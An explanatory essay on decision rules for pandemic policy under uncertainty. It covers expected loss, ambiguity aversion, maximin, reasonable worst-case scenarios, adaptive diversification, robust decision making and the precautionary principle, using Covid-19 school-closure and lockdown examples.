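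Ranking policies by expected loss avoids both weaknesses, because adding an option leaves the ranking of the others unchanged and changing the baseline subtracts the same average amount from every policy's expected loss. However, someone has to supply the probability.

### How wide a range?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds red and black in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black, and no single estimate of the second urn's mixture can explain both preferences.

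An ambiguity-averse government can use a range of probabilities. Suppose its best guess is that the virus has a 15 percent chance of being severe, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 5 to 40 percent. At 15 percent, light measures have the lowest expected loss. At 40 percent, the least favourable figure in the range, the expected losses are £54bn for strict measures, £51bn for moderate and £66bn for light. A government that judges each policy by that figure therefore chooses moderate measures. If the range extended to 50 percent, it would choose strict ones. Maximin is the extreme case, in which the range runs from 0 to 100 percent. People can argue about how wide the range should be, and new evidence can narrow it.

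*Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis* (Berger et al., 2020) applies several rules for deciding how long to close schools. It considers three models of the virus. In one, the virus spreads mainly between children, as influenza does, and the best closure lasts 20 weeks. In another, children hardly infect each other and schools should stay open. In the third, closure helps less as time goes on, and the best length is 10 weeks.

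| Rule | Length of closure |
|---|---|
| Expected value, with equal weight on each model | 10 weeks |
| Extra weight on models with bad results | 12 weeks |
| Worst expected value over a range of weights | 13 weeks |
| Maximin | 20 weeks |

The 20 weeks come from treating the influenza-like model as the worst case, which is reasonable if the government counts the whole toll of the epidemic. If it counted only the benefit of closing schools over leaving them open, the worst case would be the model in which closure achieves nothing, and the maximin choice would be to keep schools open.

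Berger and colleagues propose that governments include a decision analyst among their advisers. Ministers would decide as usual and then ask whether any formal rule could justify the decision. In *Navigating uncertainty* (2021), a Bocconi University statement, Valentina Bosetti, one of the researchers, says that choosing the best rule is hard but that the approach "can help weed out bad solutions". In the school example, no model supports a 30-week closure, so a minister who wanted one would have to find another reason for it.

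The analyst would also remind ministers of uncertainties they tend to forget. Even a model with the right inputs can't predict chance events, different models give different results, and every model leaves something out. In Chicago Booth's *How to Make Rational, Transparent Pandemic Policy*, Lars Peter Hansen warns against "the policy maker of one model", who finds a model that supports a favourite policy and becomes too confident in it.

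A minister could abuse the rules in the same way, by deciding on a 20-week closure and then citing maximin to justify it. The proposal would work better if the government had to name its rule before it saw the results. An analyst also needs numbers to apply a rule, and the British Treasury had not estimated the economic losses with or without a lockdown.

### Britain's reasonable worst case

British officials had a formal way of handling uncertainty, the "reasonable worst-case scenario". According to the National Risk Register, a risk must have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring to qualify. Bradley and Roussos argue in *Following the Science* that such a scenario cannot justify a choice of policy, because how bad the epidemic gets depends on the policy chosen.

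The loss table avoids this problem because its columns describe the virus, which the government can't change. The reproduction number, R, can't serve as a column because restrictions alter it. The government's modellers dealt with this by agreeing values of R with the Cabinet Office after ministers had decided which rules to relax. Their "worst case" therefore assumed that the chosen policy would work about as well as planned. Bradley and Roussos note that actual results were often worse, and this assumption may be why.

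The scenario is more useful to people who have to take the policy as given, such as a hospital manager deciding how many beds to clear. For the manager, running out of beds is much worse than having some to spare. Bradley and Roussos recommend giving ministers the whole range of plausible scenarios and telling them how confident scientists are in that range. Ministers can then see whether a policy is best in most of the scenarios or in only one.

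### Does uncertainty favour stricter rules?

Many people argued in 2020 that governments should hold back from drastic measures because they knew so little. Barnett and colleagues tested this with a model that combines an epidemic with a simple economy. The planner in the model can put any share of the population in "quarantine", which covers everything from school closures to stay-at-home orders. Quarantined people do not work and are less likely to catch or spread the virus.

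The planner is unsure about four things, each of which has two possible values:

- the reproduction number at the start, 1.5 or 4.5
- the share of infected people who die, 0.5 or 2 percent at first, rising as hospitals fill
- the effectiveness of quarantine, 35 or 65 percent
- the GDP lost if half the population is quarantined for six weeks, about 6 or 9 percent

These make 16 combinations. A planner who knew which one was true would quarantine between 0 and 80 percent of the population for up to nearly a year, depending on the combination.

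An ambiguity-averse planner begins by giving all 16 equal weight and then shifts weight towards those that would do the most damage. In simplified form,

adjusted weight ∝ starting weight × e^(loss ÷ ξ)

where a smaller ξ (the Greek letter xi) means a stronger aversion to ambiguity. In the loss table, suppose the starting chance of severity is 15 percent and ξ is £50bn. The government then treats severity as 39 percent likely when it judges moderate measures and as 74 percent likely when it judges light ones, because light measures do so badly in a severe epidemic. It ends up choosing moderate measures, although light ones have the lower expected loss at 15 percent.

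Barnett and colleagues compared this ambiguity-averse planner with one who kept the weights equal. The equal-weights planner imposed no quarantine at first, quarantined about half the population by week 8 and ended the quarantine by week 15. The ambiguity-averse planner quarantined a quarter of the population at once and 60 percent by week 10, and kept some quarantine for nearly 25 weeks. When the true values were the averages of the possible ones, about 1.5 percent of the population died under the equal-weights policy. The ambiguity-averse policy reduced that by 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points.

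Uncertainty about how fast the virus spreads, how deadly it is and how well quarantine works made the planner stricter. Uncertainty about the economic cost made the planner more lenient, but the effect was smaller. Barnett and colleagues explain that underestimating the virus may let it get out of control and cause deaths, which are permanent, while underestimating the cost of quarantine reduces output only temporarily.

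The model doesn't directly include voluntary caution. In its worst cases, people keep meeting as usual unless the planner quarantines them, so the danger of doing too little is measured against something close to the unmitigated scenario. That probably exaggerates the case for strictness. The low value assigned to a life weakens it. A death counts only as the permanent loss of an average person's output, or roughly $2m at the model's discount rate, far below the figures American agencies use.

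The result was less one-sided in an earlier draft, *Epidemic Responses Under Uncertainty* (Barnett, Buchak and Yannelis, May 2020), where uncertainty about the disease did not always call for stricter rules. The draft treated the spread and deadliness of the virus as uncertain but the economic cost of quarantine as known, leaving uncertainty about that cost for later work. Uncertainty made a planner who initially underestimated the virus much stricter. A planner who initially overestimated it behaved almost as if there were no uncertainty, because infections stayed low and extra quarantine would have been expensive.

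### Harm that cannot be undone

The 2023 result depends on the assumption that productivity returns to normal once quarantine ends. Total output in the United States did roughly recover, with GDP passing its pre-pandemic level in the first half of 2021. But the effects of lost schooling take decades to show up in GDP.

In the model, permanently losing 0.25 percent of output is as bad as losing 0.25 percent of the population. Suppose the ambiguity-averse planner's extra ten weeks of quarantine also close schools, and every pupil permanently loses five weeks of learning. If a year of school raises earnings by 9 percent, each pupil loses about 1.2 percent of future earnings. Once all these pupils are working, they make up more than a quarter of the workforce, so output is about a third of a percent lower for several decades. After discounting, that would cancel roughly half of the planner's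 gain from the lives saved. The planner could avoid most of this loss by keeping schools open, but the model has only one kind of quarantine.

The virus can also do lasting harm to people it doesn't kill. The 2020 draft mentions possible permanent lung damage but leaves it out of the calculation. A model that counted both lasting health harm and lasting economic harm might still support stricter rules, but the reason could no longer be simply that deaths are permanent and economic losses are not.

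The 2023 model also leaves out learning, which is the main reason irreversibility matters. A government that expects better information soon should put extra value on choices it can reverse. Suppose it will know within a month whether the virus is severe. If it starts with strict measures, it loses £15bn if the virus proves mild and the measures are relaxed, and £60bn if the virus proves severe. If it starts with light measures, it loses £10bn in the mild case but £120bn in the severe one, because infections multiply during the month before it tightens the rules.

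Starting with strict measures has the lower expected loss if the chance of severity is above about 8 percent. That threshold was about 45 percent when the government had to commit to one policy for the whole epidemic. If the month of strict measures also does £15bn of lasting harm, for example by bankrupting sound businesses, the threshold rises from 8 to about 31 percent. The case for acting first and learning later is much stronger if the government also keeps those businesses from failing.

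### Trying more than one policy

Manski suggests that a government which doesn't know the best policy should use different policies in different places. He compares this to investing in several assets. Some places will end up with the worse policy, but not the whole country, and everyone can learn from the results. As the evidence comes in, the government would move more places to the policy that is working. He calls this approach "adaptive diversification".

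Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, restates the mathematics. With two policies, the largest regret is smallest when

share under strict = M(strict) ÷ (M(strict) + M(light))

where M(strict) is the most by which strict measures could beat light ones, and M(light) is the most by which light ones could beat strict ones. In the loss table these are £90bn and £40bn, so strict measures should cover 69 percent of the country. The regret is then about £28bn whether the virus is severe or mild. With a single national policy it could reach £40bn under strict measures or £90bn under light ones.

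In May 2020 a *Washington Post* editorial called the differences between American states "a deadly game of trial and error". Manski replied that a uniform policy makes sense only if someone knows what the best policy is and that it is the same everywhere. The differences produced evidence, including Goolsbee and Syverson's comparison of businesses across borders. But the states had not chosen their policies at random, which makes such comparisons harder to interpret. Manski proposed that the federal government use incentives to encourage a better mix of policies.

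Some object that treating similar people differently is unfair. Manski answers that everyone starts with the same chance of getting each policy, though he accepts that they are treated unequally once the policies are assigned.

A more serious difficulty is that infections cross borders. The formula assumes that the results in one place don't depend on the policy in another, as Montiel Olea and colleagues state explicitly for divided policies of this kind. If infections keep spreading from a region with light measures to its neighbours, the strict regions bear the burden of their restrictions but lose much of the benefit. Diversification therefore suits some decisions better than others. Varying school reopening dates would probably affect mostly local families, but leaving some borders open within a country could defeat the purpose of closing the rest.

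### A stress test in California

A government can reject a plan without knowing any probabilities if another plan does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. The rejected plan is then called "dominated".

In *Reopening California*, Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues (2021) used a method called Robust Decision Making to find which of 78 strategies for lifting restrictions were not dominated. According to *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown*, analysts using this method simulate each strategy in thousands or even millions of possible futures and look for strategies that do acceptably well in all or most of them, rather than trying to predict the most likely future. For California, the unknowns included how many people would accept a vaccine, how far vaccination would reduce transmission, and what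 new variants would do.

The researchers found that some plans that seemed sensible led to both unnecessary deaths and unnecessary days of restrictions. Plans with a fixed threshold, such as reopening whenever cases fall below a set number, could do worse than those whose threshold changed over time. One likely reason is that the same number of cases leads to fewer deaths once most older people are vaccinated, so a threshold that is right in January is too strict by June. PreventionWeb's *Reopening under uncertainty* lists the researchers' advice, which is to encourage cheap precautions, begin cautiously, adjust as people are vaccinated, and prefer gradual changes to abrupt ones.

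Someone using this method must still decide what counts as acceptable. *Robust Policy in Times of Pandemic* (Van den End and Ben-Haim, 2021) defends a related approach called robust satisficing, in which a government sets a minimum standard and chooses the policy that meets it under the widest range of conditions. Suppose the government will accept an expected loss of up to £55bn. Given the losses in the table, strict measures meet that standard if the chance of a severe virus is at most 50 percent, but moderate measures meet it only up to 46 percent, so strict measures are more robust. Lowering the limit slightly, to £50bn, reverses the choice, because moderate measures then meet it up to 38 percent, while strict ones fail unless the virus is certain to be mild.

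### Precaution on both sides

On 26 January 2020, when China had reported only about 2,000 cases, Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Nicholas Taleb published a short note calling for immediate limits on travel and contact. They argued that epidemic sizes in a closely connected world have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than past averages suggest. They also argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when a possible outcome is ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Someone who accepts a 1 percent risk of ruin every year has a 63 percent chance of being ruined within a century, however good the other years are. They accepted that cutting mobility would have a cost, but argued that a society that repeatedly failed to do so would eventually be ruined.

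The epidemiologist John Ioannidis drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lack of knowledge. In an article for the medical news site STAT on 17 March, he wrote that "prepare-for-the-worst reasoning" was leading to extreme measures that nobody knew to be effective. He thought the virus might kill between 0.05 and 1 percent of the people it infected, and called for testing random samples of the population to find out. He illustrated with a calculation: if 1 percent of Americans caught the virus and 0.3 percent of those died, the country would have about 10,000 deaths. The country passed that number within three weeks, mainly because far more than 1 percent of Americans were catching the virus.

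Barnett and colleagues present Ioannidis as believing that uncertainty was a reason for looser rules. Their 2020 draft quotes more of the passage, in which he says that without data nobody could know whether Britain's decision to keep schools open was "brilliant or catastrophic". He was mainly asking for evidence, and he was right that governments needed it. But waiting for it also did harm while infections were growing so fast.

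The two articles appeared seven weeks apart, which explains part of their disagreement. Travel limits in January would have been fairly cheap and easy to reverse. By mid-March, many countries were deciding whether to close most of public life, at a cost nobody had estimated. A person could consistently have supported the January proposal and wanted better evidence before agreeing to a long lockdown.

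Cass Sunstein raised the best-known objection to the precautionary principle long before Covid-19. If the principle tells governments to avoid any action that might cause serious harm, it forbids every option, because doing nothing can cause serious harm too. It seems to give clear advice only because people notice one danger and overlook the others, partly through probability neglect. Ioannidis applied worst-case reasoning to lockdowns, warning that if they lasted months or years they might eventually put billions of lives at stake. A government that tried to rule out both this outcome and the worst case for the virus could neither lock down nor stay open.

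In a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops, Taleb and his co-authors had already limited the principle to harm that can spread through a whole system and end in ruin, which answers part of this objection. A recession is terrible, but countries recover from recessions, so on this view a recession and a pandemic are not equal risks.

The limit makes the principle consistent, but also less useful for judging lockdowns. In late January nobody could rule out that the virus was far deadlier than it proved to be. By mid-March the Imperial team estimated that 0.9 percent of those infected would die. That meant an enormous number of deaths, but not the ruin of a society, and ministers had to weigh those deaths against other harms.

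The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers another way to limit precaution. He argues that maximin is reasonable when nobody has reliable probabilities, when the other options could lead to something unacceptable, and when people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk. The choice in the loss table doesn't meet the last condition, because a government that chooses strict measures gives up £40bn if the virus is mild. Maximin would be easier to defend if strict measures cost only £11bn in a mild epidemic, £1bn more than light ones. The January proposal to limit travel was much closer to that case than the March lockdowns were.
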